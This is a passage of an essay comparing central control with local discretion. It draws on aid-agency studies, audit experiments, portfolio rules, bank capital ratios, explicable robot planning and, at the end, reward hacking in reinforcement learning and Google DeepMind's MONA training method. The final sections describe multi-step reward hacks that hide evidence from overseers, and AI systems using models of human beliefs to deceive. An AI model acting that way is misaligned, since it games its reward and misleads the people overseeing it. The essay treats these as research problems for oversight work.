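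Headquarters cannot watch field staff directly, so it sets targets and asks for reports. USAID, then the American government's main aid agency, tracked its projects with about 200 standard indicators (down from 500) and many custom ones. Andrew Natsios, who once ran the agency, said it suffered from "Obsessive Measurement Disorder".

Targets draw staff towards work they can count and defend, and may have a similar effect on AI agents trained on their overseers' approval. Targets also affect what staff bother to learn. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued that people will not gather information they have no authority to use. One USAID employee told Honig that very few of her colleagues learned much about the world just beyond the embassy walls, because they had no way to use it. In Scott's cases, planners overrode knowledge that people already had, whereas staff at an agency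 like this may never acquire it. If a manager asked them what the rules were suppressing, they might honestly answer that it was nothing much.

Managers often impose these controls because they answer to superiors of their own. *Managing Better* (Honig, 2020) traces many of the unhelpful ones to legislatures and executive boards that want agencies to account for their performance. An agency that fears for its budget needs figures to show, even if its managers know the figures are a poor measure of results.

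There are also good reasons for control. Field staff can enrich themselves, favour people they like, pursue their own plans or be wrong. Honig calls giving them more freedom a second-best strategy, worth choosing only where tight control would do more damage.

### Nine agencies in stable and fragile countries

For his book *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), Honig collected evaluations of more than 14,000 projects from nine agencies, including the World Bank, the European Commission and DFID, then Britain's aid ministry. His article uses 9,312 projects in 140 countries from 1994 to 2013. Each project has a success rating from 1 to 6, and the average is 4.3.

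Honig scored each agency's autonomy from 0 to 1, using surveys that followed the Paris Declaration, a 2005 agreement between donors and recipient countries on how to make aid more effective. The score is an average of indicators such as how far an agency used the recipient government's financial systems, how predictable its payments were, and how much of its aid was tied to purchases from the donor country. He measured the unpredictability of the setting with the State Fragility Index, which combines measures of security, governance, and economic and social development. The index ran from 0 to 25 in his data.

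Projects did worse in more fragile countries, but the drop was much smaller for the more autonomous agencies. In Honig's simplest model:

change in rating = (−0.170 + 0.205 × autonomy) × change in fragility

Armenia scored 7 on the index in 2014 and Nigeria scored 17. The formula gives a fall of 0.55 points between a country like Armenia and one like Nigeria for the least autonomous agency in the data (autonomy score 0.56), and a fall of 0.06 for the most autonomous (0.80). When Honig adjusted for differences between individual countries and between 222 types of work, these falls shrank to about 0.27 and 0.01, and the statistical evidence for the difference between the two became weaker.

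Honig compared each agency only with itself, because a project that one agency rated 4 might have been rated 3 by another. The formula therefore cannot show which agency did better in a given country. Autonomous agencies evidently hold up better as conditions get worse, but the ratings don't show how fragile a country has to be before relying on staff's judgement works better than control from headquarters.

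Devpolicy's *A new perspective on aid delivery* (2018), a review of Honig's book, notes that the measure of success comes from the agencies' own evaluations. If an agency were equally generous to all its projects, this would not affect the result, but the result would be wrong if autonomous agencies were especially lenient about their projects in difficult places. This is less likely because Honig found the same pattern after allowing for whether project staff, an in-house evaluation office or an outside contractor had done the rating.

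I find the autonomy score more doubtful.

An agency that channels money through a recipient's treasury does not necessarily let its own staff improvise, although a small survey of aid experts produced similar autonomy scores. The sample also leaves out the ten least autonomous of the 33 agencies Honig could score, because none of them supplied ratings. USAID, which scored 0.36, was one of the ten.

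*Navigation by Judgment* (Honig 2014), an earlier paper on the full set of projects, found that the benefit of autonomy was concentrated in work whose results are hard to measure, such as building the skills of a government office, rather than in work that is fairly straightforward to measure, such as road construction.

### Trainers and resident advisers in South Africa

Honig did eight case studies of USAID and DFID projects in Liberia and South Africa to compare the two agencies directly. By one estimate, Congress specified in advance how USAID had to spend almost 75% of its budget, whereas DFID had its own cabinet minister and strong support in parliament. In Honig's South African interviews, the word "Congress" came up thirteen times and "Parliament" once.

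In the mid-2000s both agencies were trying to help South African municipalities run their services, accounts and billing. USAID's contractors mainly gave training sessions. A trainer arrived on an agreed day, taught an agreed topic for part or all of it, often in a conference room, and recorded how many people came. USAID had considered placing advisers inside the municipalities but at first decided against it, partly because their work would have been hard to measure consistently.

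The attendance figures were accurate, but there is very little evidence that the training worked. One team member recalled that municipal staff sometimes said they had other priorities and no time. A person involved described the measure as counting "bums on seats". Michelle Layte, who led the project towards its end, said that the team chose indicators because they were easier to count, and that nobody could judge the impact from them. Some members of the team could see that the sessions were failing, but they had little room to change course because they had to meet the targets.

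DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they would report on. The advisers often found ways to improve how a municipality worked, and officials could not easily sideline them because they were always there. Still, Honig does not consider the project an overwhelming success. USAID eventually placed advisers too, by some accounts because South African officials had noticed the difference, but its advisers still had to report things an outsider could verify, such as meetings held and guidelines drafted.

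A resident adviser gives a town far more help than a visiting trainer does, which could explain much of DFID's advantage. The reporting rules would still be partly responsible, because they were part of the reason USAID chose trainers. South Africa was a fairly predictable place to work, so the difficulty of measuring the work probably mattered more here than instability did.

In Liberia, DFID helped the health ministry set up an office of financial management after the civil war. DFID staff concluded that the office had the wrong people and had them replaced before any performance data was available. The office later won praise for its professionalism. Honig concedes that such stories may be a biased sample, because aid workers remember the times a rule got in their way and not the many times a rule prevented a mistake.

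### Civil servants in Nigeria and Ghana

In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) avoided the problem of self-evaluation in Nigeria's civil service by using independent engineers' assessments of how complete each of 4,700 public projects was. They also surveyed the organisations responsible, adapting a method that the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen developed for firms, in which interviewers score managers' answers to open questions. One score, for autonomy, measured how far staff contributed to policy and could adapt projects to circumstances. Another, for incentives and monitoring, measured how far the organisation collected and reviewed performance indicators and rewarded staff based on them.

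Completion rates were about 18% higher in organisations that scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy, and about 14% lower in those that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring.

Rasul and Rogger then worked with Martin Williams on a similar study in Ghana. *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (2018) again linked autonomy to more completed projects and monitoring to fewer. This time, most of the projects were not infrastructure. A policy brief from the International Growth Centre (2017) counts 3,628 projects and tasks in 31 organisations, of which 29% concerned managing staff. The researchers measured completion from progress reports, which are easier to embellish than an engineer's assessment.

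Neither study shows that monitoring caused the failures. A government may monitor struggling ministries more closely than capable ones, which would produce the same pattern even if monitoring helped a little. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the amount of discretion and measuring the effect.

### Experiments that moved discretion

Oriana Bandiera and three other economists ran an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, with about 600 officials who bought everyday supplies for government offices. Officials normally needed government accountants to approve each purchase. The researchers gave some officials more cash to spend without prior approval and limited the documents that accountants could demand. Prices fell by about 9% with no loss of quality, and fell most where accountants tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. *Autonomy*, the researchers' summary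 on VoxDev, argues that checks before purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested inspectors' discretion. The law set a minimum number of inspections for polluting factories, but the regulator had too few staff to meet it and chose which factories to visit. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes how researchers paid for extra inspections at 481 plants chosen at random from 960, so the regulator could not decide where the extra visits went. Each plant would have one inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year.

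The treated plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that they complied only slightly more often. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. The researchers estimated, using a model fitted to the experiment, that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Nobody ran the two systems side by side. The regulator's officers evidently knew something useful that the rule ignored, but their information about pollution was still poor, and better monitoring of the factories would have reduced emissions further.

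### Audited roads in Java

The strongest evidence for control comes from Indonesia, where villages were building gravel roads with government grants of about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages on Java. A project ordinarily had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials in some villages learned that auditors would certainly come and read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

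Olken measured theft independently of the village accounts and the auditors. His engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team also built test roads to measure how much material is normally lost in honest construction. Missing expenditure was the difference between what a village claimed to have spent and what the road should have cost.

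In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing. The audits reduced this to 19.2%, a fall of almost a third. Most analyses of the data show a reduction of about eight percentage points, though one shows a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The officials had been overstating quantities rather than prices, which are easier for an outsider to check. An audit cost $335 per village and reduced theft by an estimated $468. Olken also does a fuller calculation that counts the longer life of a better-built road, and estimates a net benefit of about $245 per village.

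The audits also show how people adapt to inspection. Auditors did not check who worked on the road, and project officials gave more of the jobs to their own relatives. Olken interprets this as a possible substitute for stealing, though officials may also have hired relatives because they trusted them. Auditors reported a problem in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as incomplete receipts or badly kept ledgers, that would seldom lead to a conviction.

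Still, audited villages with better administrative scores for their paperwork had less money missing, by 5.5 percentage points for each standard deviation. Audits were more effective where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimated that about 6% of spending was missing in those audited villages.

Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money raised attendance by about 40%, but had little effect on theft overall. Villagers reduced the theft of wages, which some of them stood to receive, but not the theft of gravel, where each person had little to gain from checking. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that villagers' monitoring substantially reduced missing spending where there was no audit. The effect disappeared where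 auditors were also coming. Official control can therefore displace some of the local scrutiny it is meant to strengthen.

### Who uses discretion in Italy

Evidence from Italy suggests that discretion can also go to officials who use it badly. A 2011 reform raised the maximum base price at which local authorities could negotiate public works contracts with firms they chose, from €500,000 to €1 million. VoxEU's *Public procurement*, a summary of research on the change, reports a large increase in the share of contracts that went to politically connected firms. The winning firms were also less productive, and both effects were concentrated among lower-quality authorities.

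Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2025), in *Rules, discretion, and corruption in procurement*, used a confidential database of firms and officials whom the Italian authorities had investigated for corruption. They found that negotiated contracts were associated with corruption only when officials also limited competition, and that officials under investigation chose this combination more often. Giving officials general discretion may therefore be most useful to the least trustworthy among them, but the result also suggests letting officials negotiate while preventing them from restricting who can bid.

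### When judgement does better than control

Honig and Olken studied mostly different work, which may explain why they seem to disagree about control. Honig found the least evidence that autonomy helps in road construction, where a surveyor can dig into a road and estimate how much gravel it contains. He found that autonomy did help in work like reforming a town's accounts, where the easy thing to count is attendance.

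The Nigerian results complicate this, because closer monitoring went with fewer completed projects even though engineers could assess the projects. A plausible explanation is that the targets measured something other than the projects, so it helped little that the projects could be assessed. Olken's auditors inspected the road and its accounts, while the Nigerian score describes how an organisation tracked and rewarded staff who had many other duties.

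Only Honig directly tested the effect of a setting's stability. A fixed target can allow for changes that its author foresaw, so it does little harm in a country where a project can go roughly as planned. China's grain quotas were similar, leaving every region enough grain in a normal year but not when the harvest failed.

The agent's honesty is the hardest condition to apply, because headquarters usually can't tell in advance who is honest. The overseer may also be the less reliable of the two. Stationery is about as easy to price as anything a government buys, and by the other two conditions control should have worked well in Punjab, but it worked badly because the accountants delayed approvals. Before taking a decision away from someone in the field, headquarters should ask whether the person who will approve it is any more reliable.

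The timing of the check also matters. In Punjab, officials had to get approval before they acted, as an AI planner would under a comprehensibility requirement. In Indonesia, villages audited only after construction did about as well as those also audited during it, so the threat of an audit seems to have reduced theft without anyone approving each step. Checking afterwards leaves people free to use what they know, but it works only if someone can measure the result and the organisation can tolerate occasional failures. A road can be tested with core samples, and a village can resurface a bad one. There was no comparable test for the municipal accounts departments that DFID's advisers were trying to improve.

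## Simple rules in investment and banking

People who worry about comprehensible AI plans assume that a plan simple enough to understand will be brittle. Investment is a good field for testing this because, unlike the reform of a town's accounts department, an investment plan can be rerun. Anyone with past share prices can apply a simple plan and a complicated one to the same decades and see which did better.

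The simplest investment plan is to divide money equally among the available assets and restore the equal shares every month or so. A fourth-century rabbi, Isaac bar Aha, gave similar advice, which was to keep a third in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to do better in theory. An investor who knows each asset's expected return, how much that return fluctuates and how closely the assets' returns move together can calculate the mix with the highest expected return for a given amount of risk. Haldane and Madouros (2012), two Bank of England officials, report in *The dog and the frisbee* that Markowitz nonetheless split his own retirement savings equally.

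### How small errors become large bets

Nobody knows the numbers that Markowitz's calculation requires, so investors estimate them from past returns, whereas an equal split requires no estimates. For 25 assets there are 350 numbers to estimate: 25 expected returns, 25 variances (which measure how much each asset's return fluctuates) and 300 covariances (which measure how the returns of each pair move together). For 50 assets there are 1,325.

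DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) made the best-known comparison of the two methods in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*. Their earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), explains the danger with two assets that are really identical. Each has an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility, or typical yearly fluctuation, of 20%. Their correlation is 0.99, so they almost always move together. The best mix is half of each, but suppose the investor overestimates the first asset's return at 9%. For two equally volatile assets, Markowitz's calculation comes down to:

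share in first asset = (first return − correlation × second return) ÷ ((1 − correlation) × (first return + second return))

Here that is 1.08 ÷ 0.17, or 635%. The investor is supposed to put more than six times their wealth into the first asset and fund this by borrowing and selling a large amount of the second. If the correlation were 0.5, the same mistake would only move the share from 50% to 59%. But when two assets are near duplicates, a one-point difference in return looks like an almost riskless profit. The lopsided portfolio appears to earn 14.4% a year but actually earns 8%, the same as an equal split, and its volatility is 26% instead of 20%.

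The calculation puts the most money into the assets with the highest estimates, which are often the ones the investor has overestimated. Richard Michaud called the calculation an "error-maximiser" in 1989. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) summarises research finding that mistakes about expected returns, which are hard to estimate, do far more damage than mistakes about covariances.

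### Fourteen models against an equal split

DeMiguel and colleagues tested 14 models on seven sets of monthly returns, including those of American industries and national stock markets. The models included Markowitz's original method and several that economists had designed to limit the damage from bad estimates. The researchers estimated each model's inputs from a fixed length of past data, usually ten years, and recorded how the resulting portfolio performed the following month. They then moved forward a month and repeated the process.

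They compared the results on three measures. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility. The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio. Turnover is how much the investor has to trade each month. No model did consistently better than the equal split.

In the draft's data on sectors of the American stock market, an investor who had known the period's returns in advance could have achieved a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38. The equal split achieved 0.19, and Markowitz's method, using estimates, achieved 0.08. An investor who used the equal split therefore gave up about half of the Sharpe ratio achievable with perfect foresight in exchange for legibility, but would have done even worse by switching to Markowitz's method. On the international data, the share of the portfolio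 that Markowitz's method put in the American index ranged from −105,096% to +32,176%.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) for 25 assets, and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, before an investor could expect it to beat the equal split. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. In simulations, the refined models also needed very long records. Optimising should do better than the equal split when the record is long, the assets are few and the best mix is much better than the equal one. The researchers recommended the equal split only as a benchmark that a more sophisticated strategy ought to beat, not as a strategy in itself.

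Crude restrictions helped the complicated models. One of the better-performing models ignored expected returns and banned negative holdings. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a 2003 proof by Jagannathan and Ma that such a ban has the same effect as reducing some of the covariance estimates. A reviewer who vetoed the 635% holding because it looked absurd would have made a similar correction without using statistics.

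### Built-in error and sensitivity to data

The reason a cruder method can win is easier to see with a single share. Suppose its true expected return is 8% and its volatility is 20%. One investor always guesses 6%, which is 2 points too low. Another uses the average of past returns, which is not systematically too high or too low but varies with the years in the record. Its typical error is 20 points divided by the square root of the number of years, or 6.3 points after 10 years, 2 points after 100 and 1 point after 400. The fixed guess is therefore the better choice until the record is 100 years long.

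Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Simple rules usually have more bias than complicated ones but less variance. Extra data reduce the variance but not the bias, so simple rules tend to do better when data are scarce and worse when they are plentiful. This assumes that old data still apply. If a share's expected return changes every 20 years, nobody can collect a century of useful records, so a changing world favours simple rules for much the same reason that a short record does.

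Haldane and Madouros generated artificial share prices from a formula and tested how well models of varying complexity forecast their volatility. With less than about two years of daily data, a simple model forecast better than the formula itself, because forecasters still had to estimate the formula's parameters. The formula overtook a much simpler model only with more than 400 years of data.

A simple rule can still do badly when conditions change, because the change may increase its bias. Ceco, Shi and Wong (2026), in *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets*, note that the equal split has historically beaten the market as a whole but lags when a few large companies come to dominate, as in a bubble. Their strategy shifts money between an equal split and the market portfolio according to forecasts. In a test on data from 1995 to 2024, it earned more than either after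 trading costs.

### When optimising pays

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025), in *In Defense of Optimization*, restate their 2010 reply to studies favouring the equal split, which they argue had naively used the last five years' returns as forecasts. When they used simple, sensible expectations instead, optimised portfolios did better on data not used in the calculation. This can explain only part of the original result, because the models that ignored expected returns did not consistently beat the equal split either.

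Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising, and gain more as they consider more assets. DeMiguel and colleagues had found that optimising worked less well with more assets. The results differ because an extra asset is an opportunity only for investors who can forecast its return, and otherwise adds another source of error. Investors seldom know in advance whether they can make such forecasts.

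The complicated methods do better on newer data. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with returns up to 2023, including the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. The alternatives had significantly higher Sharpe ratios than the equal split in 19 of 72 comparisons, compared with 5 cases in the original study. Chance alone would produce about 7 at the threshold they used. No strategy won on every dataset.

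When Gelmini and Uberti estimated the inputs to Markowitz's method from all earlier data instead of the last ten years, its Sharpe ratio on American industries rose from 0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.22 for the equal split. On the sectors of the S&P 500, its ratio stayed well below the equal split's. The industry result needed only about 40 years of data for 11 assets, so 250 years is not a general requirement.

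Machine learning allows investors to use much more information. In *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 115 characteristics of each share, such as the company's size and valuation. The model chose the portfolio directly and took trading costs into account. In a test covering 1981 to 2020, it had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.38 after costs for an investor with $10 billion. When the researchers instead used machine-learned forecasts in Markowitz's calculation and ignored trading costs, the ratio was 2.00 before costs. But that portfolio required monthly trades worth 56 times the investor's wealth, and the costs would have been many times larger than the gains.

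Jensen and colleagues mainly compared their model with other machine-learning portfolios, so their result doesn't show how much the model gains over an equal split. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), recommends testing any complicated method against the equal split, the market portfolio and not trading at all. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) made the first of these comparisons and found that a portfolio AI agents had helped to select had a higher Sharpe ratio than an equal split of the S&P 500 between October 2021 and April 2024 (p = 0.067). This is suggestive, but the period is short and the researchers used their best models for the comparison, which makes a lucky result more likely.

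Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) made a stronger claim for complexity in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They proved that simple models can severely understate how predictable returns are, and reported that models with more parameters than observations did better at predicting the American market. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, found that when such a model had thousands of parameters and only 12 months of data, its forecast was little more than an average of those 12 returns, with the most weight on recent ones. An investor using it would buy after the market had risen and take smaller positions when the predictors were volatile. This strategy happened to work in the historical data. The method produced the same strategy on artificial data in which rises tended to reverse, and did badly there.

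If Nagel is right, the model amounted to a fairly simple rule that its users could not recognise. Had they seen the rule written down, they could have asked whether there was reason to expect it to keep working. His objection applies much less to Jensen and colleagues, who used a similar technique but with at most 512 features and decades of data on many shares. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, showed mathematically that models of this type can beat a forecast of zero only when the data contain enough signal and the investor shrinks the estimates far enough towards zero. More signal is needed if the relationship between the predictors and returns drifts over time.

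### Predicting which banks will fail

Regulators choose between simple and complicated rules when they decide how much capital a bank must have. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else has to. The simple measure is the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets. The complicated one counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones:

risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

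The first international agreement on bank capital, signed in Basel in 1988, was 30 pages long and had five risk weights. Its 2004 successor had 347 pages and let banks calculate risks with their own models.

Haldane and Madouros tested how well leverage ratios and risk-weighted ratios predicted bank failure in the financial crisis. Of about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 failed or needed government intervention. Their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', but their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different. Among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor.

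One explanation they offer is that risk weights work better for small banks because their risks are easier to measure. Another is that American regulators already limited leverage, so banks may have met the limit while buying riskier assets. The same reasoning could explain the result for the large banks. Before the crisis, the international rules set a minimum only for the risk-weighted ratio, which gave banks a reason to make that ratio look good. Whichever ratio regulators enforced may have become a worse guide to a bank's health, as happens with any proxy objective.

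Another experiment is less open to this objection. Haldane and Madouros repeatedly drew random samples of the American banks, fitted models to them and used the models to predict which of the other banks failed. With samples of 100 banks, a model with five indicators did worse than any one of the indicators alone, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of how much cash and easily sold assets a bank held.

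Kwak (2012), in a blog post on the speech, notes that supporters of simple rules also consider them easier to monitor and harder to game. It is doubtful that a leverage limit is harder to game, since a bank can satisfy it while taking on more risk. Haldane and Madouros favoured giving the two ratios equal status. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up study for the Bank of England, concluded more cautiously that simple methods can sometimes beat complicated ones in setting capital requirements, especially when data are limited. Trapanese, in *Regulatory complexity uncertainty and systemic risk*, reports that the final version of the next Basel agreement moved some way back towards simplicity.

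### Simple rules and uniform systems

An investor who splits money equally among 25 assets follows a simple rule but owns many different things. Like other simple rules, an equal split risks being somewhat wrong all the time, but if one asset becomes worthless, the loss is only 4%. A uniform system, such as a spruce monoculture, risks failing everywhere at once because its parts are alike.

A complicated rule can also make a system more fragile. The Basel rules that Haldane and Madouros criticised required much less capital for lending to other financial firms than for lending outside the financial sector. This encouraged banks to depend on one another, so trouble at one could spread. A leverage limit treats all assets alike, so it doesn't push banks towards any particular one. Similarly, if every large investor adopted the same machine-learning model, however good, many of them would try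 to sell the same shares on the same day.

A simple rule does not protect an investor from concentrated risk. Splitting money equally among 25 technology companies is as easy to understand as splitting it equally among 25 industries, but a fall in technology shares would hit the whole technology portfolio.

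## AI planners limited to what people expect or approve

Robotics researchers can easily measure how much cost is added by requiring a plan not to surprise a person watching. They use a planning program to find the lowest-cost plan for a task, then a plan that would not surprise the observer, and subtract one cost from the other. In the late 2010s, a laboratory at Arizona State University did this with simple robots and called the unsurprising plans explicable. An explicable plan is close to what a human observer would expect, given the observer's own understanding of the task. Explicability is stricter than comprehensibility, because people can often understand a surprising plan once they are told the reason for it.

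### The robot in front of the window

In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot that has to darken a room and can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or stand in front of the window. The last option may use the least battery power, so a program that minimises energy would choose it, but the person who gave the order might well think the robot had broken down.

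A planning program uses a model of the task that lists the starting situation, the goal and the possible actions, with the conditions, effects and cost of each action. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and its cost is the total cost of those actions. A person observing a robot that plans this way also has a model of what the robot can do, but it is usually incomplete or out of date. Where the two models differ, the robot's lowest-cost plan can look wasteful or even impossible to the observer, although neither has reasoned incorrectly.

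A program has no direct access to the observer's model, so Zhang and colleagues had people label each action in a plan with the task it seemed to serve. If a rover drives to a square and straight back for no visible reason, the observer leaves those actions unlabelled. The share of labelled actions is the plan's explicability score. They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels for new plans, and the planner used these predictions to choose between plans. In simulated rover problems, where a fixed rule replaced the human labellers, plans chosen for being easy to follow took an average of 6.5% more steps than ordinary ones, with a range of 0.4% to 12%.

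The researchers also tried the method on a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. Thirteen people watched recordings of the robot and rated how comprehensible its plans were. The explicable plans averaged 9.65 out of 10 and the most efficient plans 6.92. The researchers had picked problems in which the most efficient plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary work. Still, someone working beside a warehouse robot has good reason to want it to move as expected.

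### Conforming or explaining

The robot could instead keep its cheapest plan and correct the observer's model, for instance by reporting that a certain block is heavy. The Arizona group called this model reconciliation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combined conforming and explaining in a single calculation. Their planner considers pairs of a plan and an explanation, where the explanation is a set of facts that would make the plan look like the best one available to the observer. It chooses the pair with the lowest score:

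score = number of facts explained + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the cheapest plan)

The number α is how many facts the robot should be willing to explain to save one unit of cost. A high α gives cheap plans with long explanations, and an α of zero gives the plan that needs the least explaining. (Zhang and colleagues used the same letter for the weight on matching expectations, so a high α has the opposite effect in their formula.)

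Suppose a robot has three possible plans. The first uses 10 units of resources, but an observer would have to learn three facts to accept it. The second uses 12 units and requires explaining one fact. The third uses 16 units and needs no explanation because the observer already expects it.

| Plan | Cost | Facts | Score | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
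| Middle | 12 | 1 | 1 + 2α | 1.2 | 2 | 5 |
| Expected | 16 | 0 | 6α | 0.6 | 3 | 12 |

Switching from the expected plan to the middle one saves 4 units and requires one fact. Switching from the middle plan to the lowest-cost one saves 2 more units and requires two more facts. The expected plan is therefore best when α is below 0.25, the middle plan when α is between 0.25 and 1, and the lowest-cost plan when α is above 1.

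If the robot could explain nothing, legibility would make its plan 6 units worse, the whole difference between the expected plan and the best one. Explaining one well-chosen fact reduces that loss to 2 units, and explaining three removes it. A rule that forbids surprising plans can therefore lead to much worse plans than a rule that requires someone to explain them.

In a more fanciful example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a software update lets a Mars rover carry all its rock and soil samples at once, but a Martian spying on the rover knows only an older, very cautious version. Once in position, the rover can take a photograph in one action. The Martian expects it first to collect a soil sample, transmit the data, drop the sample, collect a rock sample and transmit that data. Those five extra actions would only match the Martian's outdated belief. The alternative is to explain up to six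 changes to the Martian, who is impatient.

Sometimes no workable plan matches what the observer expects. In the group's main example, a robot explores a damaged building for a commander who has only the old map. Rubble has blocked the route the commander expects, while collapsed walls have opened new ones. In the plan that needs the least explanation, the robot has to tell the commander only one fact, that a passage is blocked, but it must clear rubble from another passage on the way. The plan that takes the least effort to carry out goes through the new openings and requires explaining three facts. The robot might reasonably choose the plan that needs less explanation if the radio link were poor or the commander were busy with the rest of the operation.

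The method assumes that the program has an accurate copy of the observer's model and that the observer reasons perfectly from it. To find the best explanation, the program searches altered versions of the observer's model, changing one fact at a time and solving a new planning problem for each version. In tests on six standard problems, this took between 1 and 45 seconds when the two models differed in two places, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when they differed in ten. The score also counts every fact as equally easy to absorb, which is true of changes to a map but would not be true of an explanation of how a drug works.

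### Players in the commander's seat

Chakraborti and colleagues tested these ideas on 27 people who played the commander in a game. Each player saw 12 maps with a route for the robot and judged whether each route was the best possible or merely workable. Players gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation.

The lowest-cost plans averaged 5.5 units and required explaining 2.5 facts. Compromise plans averaged 8.5 units and required explaining one fact. The plans that players would expect from their own maps averaged 16 units, nearly three times the lowest cost, though this ratio is rough because the averages come from partly different sets of maps. The increase is also far larger than the 6.5% in the simulated rover problems, where the planner looked for plans that were easier to follow but did not have to fully match an observer's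 outdated map. The cost of meeting expectations evidently depends heavily on how wrong the expectations are.

Players asked for explanations much more often about the other plans, but even when the robot followed the expected plan, they asked about a third of the time. The researchers think they did so partly because the scoring made them cautious and partly because people cannot always pick out the best route on a map they know. A robot that takes a less efficient route to be understood may therefore still have to explain itself.

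In a further paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked 22 people to take the robot's role and justify a route to a teammate with a faulty map. Twelve of them only had to convince the teammate that the route was correct and the best available, and most listed every difference between the two maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the smallest sufficient set of facts, as the planning program would. Some people added comparisons with other routes or their costs, which the program's explanations did not include.

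Most players in the commander's game who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. However, all the robot's explanations were true, and it could carry out every plan in the game, although the researchers had warned players of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible one. The result is good evidence that people can use a true explanation, but little evidence of whether they would catch a false one.

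That gap matters because an AI system that models human beliefs can also use those models for deception, as Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a review of several years of the group's research. The commander cannot check whether a wall has collapsed and has to trust the robot's report, much as Scott's outsider has to trust a local guide.

### Training on approval

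Explicable planning assumes that the robot's own measure of how good a plan is is correct, so the short route is better and the observer is misinformed. Many AI systems instead learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system, usually called an agent, tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training strengthens the choices that led to more reward. In open-ended work such as writing software, designers can seldom specify a reward that captures exactly what they want. A surprising plan may then be an excellent idea, or it may exploit a flaw in the reward, which researchers call reward hacking.

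*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, January 2025) proposed a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets reward hacks that take several steps, in which an early action sets up a later one, and is meant to work even when people cannot detect them. These hacks are hard to catch because each step can look harmless and the early steps can interfere with the evidence people use to judge the rest.

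At each step, the two kinds of training push the agent to maximise the expected value of different sums:

ordinary reinforcement learning: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

MONA: r₀ + A

r₀ is the reward for the present step; r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for later steps; and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the present step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer, who can be a person or another AI system, has to make this forecast without seeing what the step leads to. Later outcomes never affect how training treats an earlier step.

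When an agent takes a step that sets up a trick nobody else would foresee, ordinary training reinforces that step if the trick later brings reward. MONA does not count the later reward, and the overseer's forecast does not include it, so the agent has no reason to set up the trick. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only for reasons the overseer can see.

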